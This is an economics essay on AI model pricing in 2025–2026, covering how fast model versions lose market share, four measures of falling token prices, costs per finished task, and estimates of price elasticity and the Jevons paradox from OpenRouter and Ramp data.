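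Total spending on OpenRouter kept rising while almost every model version lost its place, which may mean that customers keep buying AI but don't stay with one model. Alternatively, OpenRouter's customers may switch more than other buyers do, since people who want to switch models have the most reason to use an aggregator. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11 percent of enterprise teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

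The enterprise figures support the second reading on switching between developers, but they also show that most large customers replace their models. Consumer apps probably do so even faster, because their developers usually make a new model the default when they release it. But Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found in another service's request logs that customers kept using older open-weight versions after newer ones came out. Rapid replacement of versions is probably common across the market, while OpenRouter's data exaggerate how often customers leave for another developer.

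The difference matters to a model developer that has to recover its training costs. Suppose a version costs $500 million to develop, and the developer keeps 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run the model. The table shows the annual revenue run-rate the version would need in its fourth week to repay that cost. The first four rows use the rate of decline on OpenRouter and a 10 percent discount rate, as Zhang and colleagues do. The last row assumes more loyal customers.

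| Loss of share | Annual growth of the market | Run-rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| As on OpenRouter | None | $2.1 billion |
| As on OpenRouter | 2.7-fold | $1.6 billion |
| As on OpenRouter | 4.5-fold | $1.3 billion |
| As on OpenRouter | 12.6-fold | $0.7 billion |
| Half each year | None | $0.7 billion |

If the market didn't grow, loyal customers would cut the run-rate a developer needs by about two thirds. A developer with customers like OpenRouter's has to earn most of its money back within a few months or depend on very fast market growth.

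Developers can also spread costs over several versions, because they reuse data, methods and sometimes the same underlying model. Zhang and colleagues estimate, with a wide margin of error, that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 40 to 50 percent a year. A version's share of spending falls far faster. No developer discloses how much of its spending goes into work it can reuse. Zhang and colleagues calculate that at least three quarters of the spending on individual versions only replaces what competitors have made obsolete.

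Under either reading, a developer has to keep paying for new models. By the same formula, a developer with 27 percent of the market that stopped releasing new models would keep about an eighth of that share after a year. Customers who stay with one developer give it more time to recover its costs, but they still expect upgrades.

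## How far have AI prices fallen?

New models displace old ones largely because they do more for the same money. Estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from about 50% to more than 90%, yet the cost of running the very best models has risen. These findings differ partly because they describe four different prices.

| Price | What it is | How researchers measure it | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|---|
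| Price of a fixed level of capability | The cost of matching a given test score | They compare models with the same score at different dates | Down 2- to 30-fold a year |
| List price of the best model | The posted price per million tokens for a developer's top model | They read price pages | No steady trend |
| Blended price | Total spending divided by total tokens | They use marketplace logs or customers' bills | Roughly flat in 2025, then down 83% on OpenRouter in 2026 |
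| Cost of a finished task | The cost of all the tokens used to get one job done, including failed attempts | They run a set of tasks and add up the bill | Down for old tasks on cheap models, up for the newest models |

### The same capability for less

Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, cost $30 per million input tokens when it launched that March. Demirer and colleagues grouped models by test score, tracked the lowest input price in each group, and found that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell about a thousandfold in two years, which would bring $30 down to 3 cents.

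The research group Epoch AI measured the cost of answers instead of tokens. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) puts that fall at about 725-fold.

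Some other estimates are higher and some are lower. The software company CatalystNeuro analyzed data from Artificial Analysis in *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* and found that prices fell thirtyfold in a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a 5- to 10-fold fall, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found only about a twofold fall.

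| Source | Price measured | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Lowest input price for a GPT-4-class model | About two years from 2023 | About 32-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given score | Year to August 2026 | About 30-fold |
| Roodman | Lowest cost at a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
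| Zhang and colleagues | List price, adjusted for quality | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold (71%) |
| Zhu | List price, adjusted for quality | 2025 to 2026 | 2.1-fold (52%) |

The largest estimates track the cheapest model at each level of capability, while the two smallest average over many models, including ones that are poor value. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, rather than only those with the best combinations of price and score, their estimate of the price fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

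The level of capability matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on the same science exam, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An estimate for AI as a whole therefore depends on which scores are included. It also depends on the starting date, since prices may have fallen unusually fast in 2023, before Gundlach and colleagues' data begin.

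Measuring the price per token instead of the price per answer can exaggerate how far prices have fallen. A reasoning model may cost less per token than an older model but generate many more tokens, so the price per token falls faster than the price per answer.

The tests are another source of error, and they can distort a price index even when they barely affect how models rank. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, its score overstates its ability, which makes the model look cheaper for its quality than it is. When Zhu dropped the tests suspected of this, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, about two thirds of the original estimate of 0.73.

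### Falling prices without price cuts

Most of the fall came from new models, not from sellers cutting the prices of old ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated that list prices fell by 71 percent a year for models with the same capability, speed and other features. The actual prices of versions already on sale fell by only 14 percent a year on a simple average. When heavily used versions were given more weight, the average rose by 11 percent a year, mainly because Google and DeepSeek each ended a low launch price on a popular model.

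Statistical agencies measure software prices by following each product from month to month. Zhu calculates that this method would miss 87 percent of the fall in AI prices. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens all year, and in June a competitor releases an equally capable model for $3 and keeps it at that price. Buyers can now pay 70 percent less for the same capability, but the index would show no fall because neither seller has changed a price.

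### Open-weight and closed models

In December 2025, open-weight models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with the same test scores. Demirer and colleagues estimated this from the input prices of 152 models and round it to 90 percent. Their estimates ranged from 85 to 91 percent, depending on which other features they took into account.

Competition between hosts explains much of the discount, but not why anyone still pays the higher price. Open-weight models accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that test scores may not capture real differences in quality, or that buyers may care about brand, privacy and customer support. If the scores don't capture those differences, the discount for equal quality is smaller than 87 percent.

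Buyers on OpenRouter have since come to use open-weight models much more. By mid-2026 these models accounted for 69.1 percent of the tokens that the venture capitalist Tunguz could classify as open or closed. Ordinary firms have been slower to adopt them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models.

Open-weight prices are also less stable. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked 421 paid models daily from August 22 to November 19. Three quarters never changed price, and 97 percent of the 732 changes were to open-weight models. About four in ten changes restored an earlier price, so a study that takes the lowest price on a single day may record a temporary discount.

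### What the best models cost

List prices at the top of the market have moved both up and down. These are some of the American developers' posted prices per million tokens in 2026, from Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026):

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | $5.00 | $30.00 |
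| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 26 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 30 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 30 | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 30 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | $4.00 | $20.00 |

Anthropic's larger Fable 5 model cost more than any of these. Its price was $50 per million output tokens, twice that of Opus 5, according to Tunguz. Tunguz also notes that the output price of Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. In November, Google's new Gemini 4 Neon started at $3 per million input tokens, EconoTimes reported.

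Not every developer has raised prices for its top models. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-5.6 Sol as for its predecessor, and Sol's input price was a sixth of GPT-4's in 2023. The price of Anthropic's Opus line fell 20 percent between July and October. Fable 5 cost more, but buyers could keep using their existing models without paying more.

Du found no steady trend in the prices of top models, while the price of economy models halved every 1.1 years. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because Du defined top models as those whose input cost more than $5 per million tokens. A model whose price fell below that would leave the group.

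OpenAI's 80 percent cut to Luna's price on July 30 was unusual, since only about 6 percent of closed models on OpenRouter changed price between late August and mid-November. Competition from cheap Chinese models is a likely reason for the cut. OpenAI published a chart of quality and cost per task with the announcement, and Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at its old price.

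A list price is also becoming harder to state as a single number. In August, DeepSeek began charging twice as much for V4 Pro during 35 peak hours a week, according to *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026). Within the same six days, OpenAI offered a 50% discount through two resellers only and cut a list price for three months. An index that uses only the standard price on the developer's own site would miss some of these changes.

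### Why the blended price was flat and then fell

In 2025, the average price of input tokens on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million, and the average output price moved between about $2 and $4. Over the same year, the median score of the models used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis's capability index. Demirer and colleagues conclude that buyers wanted better models. By December, buyers could have bought models as good as January's for much less, but many upgraded instead. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, cost almost the same as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet it replaced.

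Prices were not flat by every measure. The data firm YipitData found that the effective price on OpenRouter fell 44 percent in the second half of 2025, as the developers xAI and Z.ai gained share. Demirer and colleagues tracked input and output prices separately and couldn't observe caching discounts. Buyers who cached more, or whose input grew faster than their output, would have paid less per token without changing either price series.

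The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell 83 percent between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, EconoTimes reports. This figure excludes free models, reseller traffic, and customers who use their own API keys.

A shift between models can produce such a fall even if no seller changes a price. Suppose model A costs $1.10 per million tokens and model B costs 10 cents:

| | Tokens on A | Tokens on B | Spending | Blended price per million |
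|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 million | 10 million | $100.00 | $1.00 |
| Buyers move work from A to B | 40 million | 60 million | $50.00 | $0.50 |
| Buyers keep using A and add new work on B | 90 million | 135 million | $112.50 | $0.50 |

The blended price halves in both cases. In the first, A's developer loses more than half its revenue. In the second, it loses none, and buyers spend more in total because they have found new uses for a cheap model.

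Buyers on OpenRouter shifted toward cheaper models in 2026. Chinese open-weight models went from a small fraction of usage in March to more than half by the summer, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent, according to the research firm Sacra (Asplund, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*). Codesota (2026) found that Anthropic's share of tokens was about 12 percent in April, down from about 25 percent a year earlier.

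November shows the effect most clearly. The average price fell 39 percent from October, but overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted almost as many price increases (123) as cuts (129). These counts don't rule out an effect from list prices, since a single cut to a very popular model could outweigh many small changes. But the mix of models was also changing fast. In the 30 days to December 7, the cheap DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 326 trillion tokens, 141 percent more than in the previous 30 days (OpenRouter).

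More caching probably also explains much of the year's fall, since the cached share for agentic keys rose from about 60 to almost 90 percent. If a model charges $1 per million tokens for new input, 10 cents for cached input and $5 for output, and output is 1 percent of tokens in both months, that rise would cut its blended price from 50 cents to 23 cents per million with no change in the model or its price list.

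This may explain why Zhang and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter fell much more slowly, by 17 percent a year. They started from list prices, which don't change when buyers cache more. The period they studied also covers 2024 and 2025 and ends before November's drop.

Prices fell much less for large companies, at least early in the year. YipitData found no meaningful change in what enterprise cloud customers paid, and these customers were moving more of their tokens to expensive models. With OpenRouter included, the overall decline was just 6 percent. Prices then began to fall more widely. Among firms on Ramp, the effective price of OpenAI's tokens fell 38 percent between August 1 and early September, to 48 cents per million, as firms moved to mid-priced models such as Terra and Sonnet (Fortune). By October, token price indexes from both Ramp and the data firm Silicon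 Data had fallen, although no single price covers the whole market (Phillips 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*).

### Cheaper tokens, more expensive tasks

The cost of a finished task depends on three things:

cost per finished task = blended price × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Agents can increase token use far more than prices fall. Suppose a developer used to paste faulty code into a chatbot and ask for advice, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. She now gives the job to an agent, which uses as many tokens as the job in the earlier billing example, most of them from text it rereads. All list prices have since halved, and cached input costs a tenth as much as new input.

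| | Chatbot, old prices | Agent, half the old prices |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 3,000 tokens: $0.009 | 200,000 tokens: $0.300 |
| Cached input | None | 1,800,000 tokens: $0.270 |
| Output | 1,000 tokens: $0.015 | 50,000 tokens: $0.375 |
| Total | $0.024 | $0.945 |
| Blended price per million | $6.00 | $0.46 |

Her blended price has fallen by 92 percent, but she pays 39 times as much for each job. She also gets more for it, since the agent edits and tests the code, whereas the chatbot only gave advice. If the agent succeeds on 60 percent of attempts and she reruns the failures, the average cost of a finished job rises to $1.58.

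Failures can also make a cheap model more expensive. A model that costs 20 cents per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs 80 cents per success, while one that costs 60 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about 67 cents. The gap widens if a person has to check each attempt.

Reported costs per task varied widely in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $10 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests at its highest effort setting, and used almost three times as many output tokens as the median model, according to Dubach. Low effort uses far fewer tokens, so the same model at the same list price can produce very different bills. Tencent says its Hy4 Flash can complete an automated task for 0.038 yuan, or about half a US cent. The two figures cover different tasks, and Tencent had an incentive to choose a flattering one.

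The cost per task has been rising for the best models. Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier models on standard tests became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science exam coincided with higher spending per question. Zhu found that the buyer's price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

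This is compatible with Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall, which is also in cost per answer, because Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. A firm that sorts the same kind of customer email every year can save nearly that much by switching each time to the cheapest adequate model. The bill per task will probably rise if a firm always runs the newest model at full effort, and the extra money may buy only a small improvement. In the summer of 2026, Tunguz calculated that GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3 achieved 96 percent of the top models' test scores at about 40 percent of the cost.

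## Do buyers spend more in total when prices fall?

In the first few weeks after AI prices fall, buyers' total spending seems to stay about the same or drop somewhat. Nobody has measured the effect over several years, and it could be quite different. Total spending has risen enormously while prices fell, but much of the increase would probably have happened without the price cuts.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1 percent fall in price. If a 1 percent price cut leads buyers to use 0.5 percent more tokens, the elasticity is 0.5 and spending falls by about 0.5 percent. If they use 2 percent more, the elasticity is 2 and spending rises by about 1 percent.

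Spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is greater than one. To see why, let p be the price, Q the number of tokens that people buy at that price, and ε the elasticity:

spending = p × Q

change in spending per unit change in price = Q + p × dQ/dp = Q × (1 − ε)

When the price falls, the seller loses money on tokens that people were already buying (the first term, Q) and gains money from selling extra tokens (the second term). The gain is larger than the loss if ε is above one.

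Ordinary percentages are misleading for large price cuts. If the price halves and buyers use twice as many tokens, spending doesn't change, yet dividing 100 percent by 50 percent gives an elasticity of 2. Logarithms give the correct answer, which is 1:

ε = ln(new tokens ÷ old tokens) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

After a 90 percent price cut, small differences in elasticity have large effects on spending:

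| Elasticity | Tokens, relative to before | Spending, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.3 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.6 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.0 | 100 times | 10 times |

### Coal, computing power and dollars

*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) traces the debate to the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared even though Watt's steam engine needed less coal for each task. In AI, computing power corresponds to the coal and tokens to the work the engines did. The Jevons paradox occurs only if token use grows so much that total computing rises even though each token needs less of it. A rise in token use after a price cut is not enough by itself, because people buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper.

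In debates about AI revenue, the claim is usually that cheaper tokens raise total spending. Demirer and colleagues derive a single condition for total computing and total spending to rise, because they assume that competition keeps the price equal to the seller's cost. If better software halves the computing needed for each token and the seller halves its price, computing and spending rise or fall together. They can move in opposite directions if the seller cuts its price for some other reason. In both rows below, the price halves and buyers use 60 percent more tokens, which is an elasticity of about 0.7.

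| Reason for the lower price | Computing used | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Each token needs half as much computing | Down 20% | Down 20% |
| The seller offers a temporary discount | Up 60% | Down 20% |

In the second case, the seller's data centers are busier but bring in less money. Full data centers are therefore weak evidence that price cuts pay for themselves.

The effect has varied across other industries. Tunguz (2026) notes in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that the volume of lighting grew 25,000-fold as it got cheaper, while revenue stayed flat as a share of the economy. Spending on copper grew. Even lighting revenue rose in dollars, though, because the economy was growing.

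### Fixed budgets and new uses

Many firms set a budget for AI and then buy as much as it allows. Dubach imagines a bank that has approved $2 million for AI contract review when its supplier cuts token prices tenfold. The bank can review ten times as many contracts for the same money, but its head of operations would struggle to justify a bigger budget for a cheaper product. The bank still spends $2 million, so its elasticity is exactly one.

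Rogelberg reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. If prices halved, an employee already at the cap could use twice as many tokens without Uber paying more. An employee below the cap might do the same work, and Uber would spend less.

But budgets usually last only a year, and cheaper tokens can make new projects worthwhile. Suppose an automated check saves a firm $5 per contract but uses $8 worth of tokens, so the firm doesn't run it. After a tenfold price cut, the firm runs the check and spends 80 cents per contract where it used to spend nothing. If enough firms find uses like this, total spending rises. Dubach cites a theoretical paper that argues agents could have this effect, because developers will let them call a model hundreds of times per task once tokens are cheap enough. Dubach considers this possible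 but expects cheaper tokens alone to leave revenue flat.

### Growth that would have come anyway

To economists, a price response is a movement along a demand curve, in which buyers want more only because the price is lower. The whole curve can also shift, so that buyers want more at every price. In AI, the curve shifts whenever a better model appears or more people learn to use agents, and prices often fall at the same time.

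Spending can rise after a price cut even if the cut didn't cause the rise. Suppose the price falls by 20 percent in the same month that a popular coding agent comes out, and token use doubles. Spending rises by 60 percent, and attributing all the growth in token use to the lower price gives an elasticity of 3.1. But if token use would have grown by 80 percent without the price cut, the cut made it only 11 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, which is an elasticity of about 0.5. Spending would then have risen by 80 percent at the old price, so the cut reduced spending.

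Anthropic's growth is also hard to attribute to lower prices alone. According to YipitData, Anthropic charged 67 percent less for Opus 4.5 in late 2025 than for its predecessor. Tunguz infers an elasticity well above one from the faster revenue growth that followed, but many customers would have wanted the new model even at the old price.

### Estimates from price differences

Demirer and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Suppose ten companies host one DeepSeek model on OpenRouter and one of them cuts its price. A new agent that made the model more popular would affect all ten, so if the host that cut its price gains tokens relative to the others, the price cut is the likely reason.

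The estimates use 32,539 daily observations, each covering one host of one model. Controlling only for the date gives an elasticity of 0.55. This is too low because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users, which hides some of buyers' response to price. Controlling for the model as well raises the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate is 1.11, which comes from comparing hosts of the same model on the same day and allowing for each host's usual popularity.

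The standard error of the last estimate is 0.22, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the response may come from software rather than from buyers' own decisions. OpenRouter customers can let software that favors lower prices choose the host, so a price cut can attract requests without any customer noticing.

The elasticity for the whole market must be lower than for a single host. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10 percent and gains 11 million tokens, of which 8 million come from the other host. The first host's elasticity is about 1.1. But total use rises by only 1.5 percent while the average price falls by roughly 5 percent, so the market's elasticity is about 0.3.

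Demirer and colleagues conclude that their result is evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They don't rule it out over longer periods, because a firm may take months to decide whether to use AI for a new task, and an analysis of daily price changes wouldn't capture that decision.

Lisk grouped each developer's models into products by tier, and also estimated how use of a product responded to its own price between August 2025 and February 2026. A product's average price can change because buyers switch between its models. To separate price changes from changes in demand, Lisk predicted prices from the number and test ratings of competing models. This works only if those features affect demand for a product only through its price, which is a strong assumption.

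Lisk estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 for a product's own price, assuming the total market was twice OpenRouter's size. Lisk had no measure of the market outside OpenRouter and had to assume its size. When the total was assumed to be 1.5 times OpenRouter's size, the estimate rose to 1.10.

These elasticities are again for single products, which can take customers from one another. Lisk's main coefficients imply that if every price on OpenRouter fell by 10 percent at once, total use there would rise by only about 1 percent. That figure is also sensitive to the assumed market size, so I would use it only to conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is lower than for one product.

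Aubakirova and colleagues found a much smaller number in their study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens. Across models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, a slope of 0.05 to 0.07. This slope compares models that differ in quality as well as price, so it doesn't show how buyers respond when one model's price falls, though Tunguz (2025) took it as evidence of weak price elasticity. If an excellent model at $10 and a mediocre one at 10 cents have equal use, the slope is zero, yet halving the price of the excellent one might attract many more buyers.

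| Source | What the estimate compares | Elasticity or slope | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model on the same day | 1.11 | Includes tokens taken from other hosts |
| Lisk | Groups of models from week to week | 0.78 | Includes tokens taken from other groups; depends on assumed market size |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | 0.05 to 0.07 | Better models cost more, so this is not an elasticity of demand |

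### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut prices enough to create a rough natural experiment. From July 27 to August 14, it halved the prices of two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, on OpenRouter. On July 30 it also cut their list prices, Terra's by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent. From then until the promotion ended, OpenRouter's customers paid 60 percent less for Terra and 90 percent less for Luna than in mid-July. The list-price cuts were closer than the promotion to the case Jevons described, because OpenAI said it had used GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, to make inference more efficient (Willison, 2026).

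OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the promotion with average daily use from July 8 to 26. Sol stayed at full price until August 17, so OpenRouter treated it as a control. The spending and elasticity figures below are calculated from the reported token growth and the deepest discounts.

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, relative to before | 10% | 40% | 100% |
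| Daily tokens, relative to before | 13.8 times | 5.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Implied spending, relative to before | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.1 | 1.9 | |
| Implied elasticity after allowing for Sol's growth | 1.1 | 1.8 | |

The spending figures may be too low because, for the first three days, customers got only the 50 percent discount. If daily volume was level throughout the promotion, spending on both models rose about 2.3-fold. But customers probably used Luna less in those three days, when it was five times its later price, so spending on it probably rose between 1.4- and 2.3-fold.

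Customers spent more on both Terra and Luna, but they may not have spent more on AI overall. The two models' combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. About three quarters of that gain came from rival companies' share, and the rest came from other OpenAI models.

At Luna's input prices, a customer who used 1 million tokens for $1.00 before the price cut would now use 13.8 million for $1.38. If the customer would otherwise have bought three quarters of the extra 12.8 million tokens from rivals, their total spending fell unless those rivals charged less than about 4 cents per million. Some open-weight models come close to that price with caching discounts, but most models cost more. For Terra, total spending would have fallen only if rivals charged more than about 90 cents per million, so Terra is better evidence than Luna that a price cut can increase total spending.

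When one company gains share, its rivals' combined share must fall, even if they don't lose any tokens. OpenRouter found that use of models from outside OpenAI rose gently during the promotion, although use of Anthropic's models did not. Rivals might have grown faster without the discounts, but the data can't show how much faster.

Another problem is that all three models launched on July 9, so the comparison period covers little more than their first two weeks, when many developers were still testing them. Use of Terra and Luna would probably have grown without a discount. Sol's 11 percent growth is only a rough guide to how much, because Sol costs more and suits different work. Some customers may also have switched from Sol to the discounted models, which would lower Sol's growth and make the discounts' effect look larger.

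Many customers left when the promotion ended. Of the more than 100,000 who had used Terra or Luna during it, about 32 percent used one of them again in the next six days, and 18 percent used at least as much per day as before. These counts give a hobbyist the same weight as a large software company, and six days is a short time to judge retention.

After the promotion ended and prices doubled, total daily use of the two models rose to 1.38 times its average during the promotion. OpenRouter attributed this mostly to "a few whales," meaning very large customers. The formula above would give an elasticity with the wrong sign, as if buyers wanted more tokens because they cost more. More likely, a few companies had tested the models at a discount and then moved large projects onto them. The increase in use during the promotion could have depended just as heavily on a few customers.

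### OpenRouter's spending plateau

Spending on OpenRouter grew 7.6-fold from early January before leveling off in the autumn of 2026, while paid tokens grew 44-fold. In the latest four weeks, paid tokens rose 39 percent from the preceding four weeks, while spending growth rounded to zero, according to EconoTimes.

If falling prices caused all the growth since January, the elasticity was about 2.2:

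ln(44) ÷ ln(44 ÷ 7.6) = 3.78 ÷ 1.76 = 2.2

This overstates the effect of falling prices, since it assumes that token purchases would not have grown from January to November without them. The table shows how the 44-fold growth would divide between falling prices and other causes at other elasticities. The last column also shows how much spending would have grown if the average price had stayed the same.

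| True elasticity | Token growth caused by lower prices | Token growth that would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2-fold | 22-fold |
| 0.8 | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| 1.0 | 6-fold | 8-fold |
| 1.5 | 14-fold | 3-fold |
| 2.2 | 44-fold | None |

Growth before 2026 gives some idea of which row is realistic. In Lisk's sample, weekly tokens rose from 3.2 trillion in late August 2025 to 9.9 trillion in late February 2026. At that pace, they would have grown about 7-fold over the 45 weeks from January to November, which implies an elasticity just above one. But OpenRouter's volume had doubled about every ten weeks since early 2024. At that pace, tokens would have grown 23-fold anyway, which implies an elasticity of only about 0.4. Falling prices may have caused some of the earlier growth, in which case both estimates are too low.

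OpenRouter also publishes a quarterly elasticity measure, which was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third, and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16. The same numbers could appear even if buyers' response to price had not changed. In the example below, the true elasticity is always 0.8, and token use would grow by 60 percent a quarter if prices stayed constant.

| Fall in price during the quarter | Growth in tokens | Measured elasticity if price gets all the credit |
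|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 5.3 |
| 40% | 141% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 233% | 1.3 |

When the price hardly moves, the elasticity estimate becomes very large because it divides ordinary growth by a small price change. YipitData estimated that OpenRouter's average price had fallen by only about 15 percent by the end of March, so most of the year's 83 percent fall came later. At an elasticity of 5.5, even a tripling of tokens in the second quarter would mean the price had fallen by only 18 percent.

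In the latest figures, tokens rose 39 percent and spending was flat, so the measured elasticity is exactly one. If any of those extra tokens would have come without a lower price, the true elasticity was below one, and the fall in prices left spending lower than it would otherwise have been. In an earlier EconoTimes comparison of October and November, tokens rose 79 percent while the average price fell 39 percent, so spending rose by about 9 percent and the measured elasticity was 1.2.

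Much of this fall in the average price comes from buyers moving to cheaper models and reusing cached text. A standard elasticity measures how buyers respond when a seller changes the price, not how much they save through choices like these.

OpenRouter's figures also exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from model developers. A company might try a model on OpenRouter, then open an account with the developer once its bill became large. Its spending would disappear from OpenRouter's data even if it kept growing. A plateau on OpenRouter could mean that buyers' total spending has stopped growing, or that some of the biggest buyers now buy elsewhere.

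### Spending by firms on Ramp

Ramp's data cover ordinary firms' direct purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they show a similar pattern in the autumn. Ramp compared the week ending October 23, 2026 with the week ending September 25:

| | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Token volume | Up 37.1% |
| Token spending | Up 8.9% |
| Blended price of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens | Down 26.8%, from 76 to 56 cents per million |

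If the fall in price caused all the growth in tokens, the elasticity was 1.4 based on the volume and spending figures, or 1.0 based on the volume and price figures. The second estimate is lower because 37.1 percent more tokens at a price 26.8 percent lower would have left spending almost flat. The figures are slightly inconsistent, even though OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 96 percent of the spending. Under either estimate, the elasticity was at or below one if at least about a quarter of the growth in tokens would have happened without the fall in price.

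The size of the price fall also depends on which weeks are compared. The average price of OpenAI's tokens on Ramp was 48 cents per million in early September, 80 cents in late September and 46 cents in late October. Starting the comparison two or three weeks earlier would have shown a much smaller fall. The data come from firms that use Ramp's tool for managing token spending, and Ramp cautions that these firms are not representative of all AI spending by its customers.

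Tunguz used a longer run of Ramp data and calculated an elasticity of 4.3, based on 11.1-fold growth in tokens and a 43 percent fall in price. But spending grew only 4.7-fold in the same comparison, which implies that the average price per token fell by 58 percent. With that price change, the elasticity would be 2.8. Like the 2.2 for OpenRouter, both estimates are flawed because they rest on the assumption that lower prices caused all the growth in tokens.

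Earlier data on Ramp's customers is good evidence that spending can grow without a fall in the average price. Their average monthly token spending rose 13-fold between January 2025 and about May 2026, according to The New Stack. The average price they paid did not peak until March 2026, at $1.15 per million tokens, Fortune reports. Most of that growth in spending must have had other causes, such as better models and wider use of agents. A supporter of the Jevons argument could reply that a dollar bought much more capable models in 2026 than in 2025, so AI had become cheaper in a way the average price doesn't show.

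The average price fell 41 percent after March, to 68 cents in early September. In August, the top 1 percent of firms by spending cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, called the decline a "crack in the AI thesis" because cheaper tokens had not produced a rush of demand for the best models. But the cut lasted only a month, and by October median spending per employee in this group was 19 percent higher than in August. One month's figures for such a small group are weak evidence in either direction.

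### Two readings of 2026

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls the growth in AI spending "Jevons paradox in action." According to Rogelberg, Slok argues that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents, automating more work and generating more code, which raises their total bill. His evidence was that the price of a token had fallen more than 90 percent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to Silicon Data's Token Expenditure Index.

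But the index may not measure total spending. Salas's *LLM Token Expenditure Index* describes it as a weighted average of the price buyers pay per million tokens. If that is right, a doubling means buyers paid twice as much per token on average, probably because they chose better models. A firm that went from buying 100 million tokens at $1 per million to 40 million at $2 would double its average price but spend 20 percent less. Slok's conclusion about total spending could still be correct, but this index wouldn't show it.

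The consulting firm Bain offers better support for Slok. It found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450 percent, which implies that spending rose 2.75-fold. But Bain attributed the growth largely to companies upgrading their models and to agents using more tokens per request, both of which could have happened without a price cut.

The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky draws the opposite conclusion from OpenRouter's November data. In *Chart of the Day* (2026), he argues that token spending is flattening and that the elasticity is falling "ever closer to zero." Growth in spending did reach zero, but OpenRouter's elasticity was 1.2. If the elasticity had been zero, buyers would have used no more tokens when prices fell, and spending would have dropped as fast as the price.

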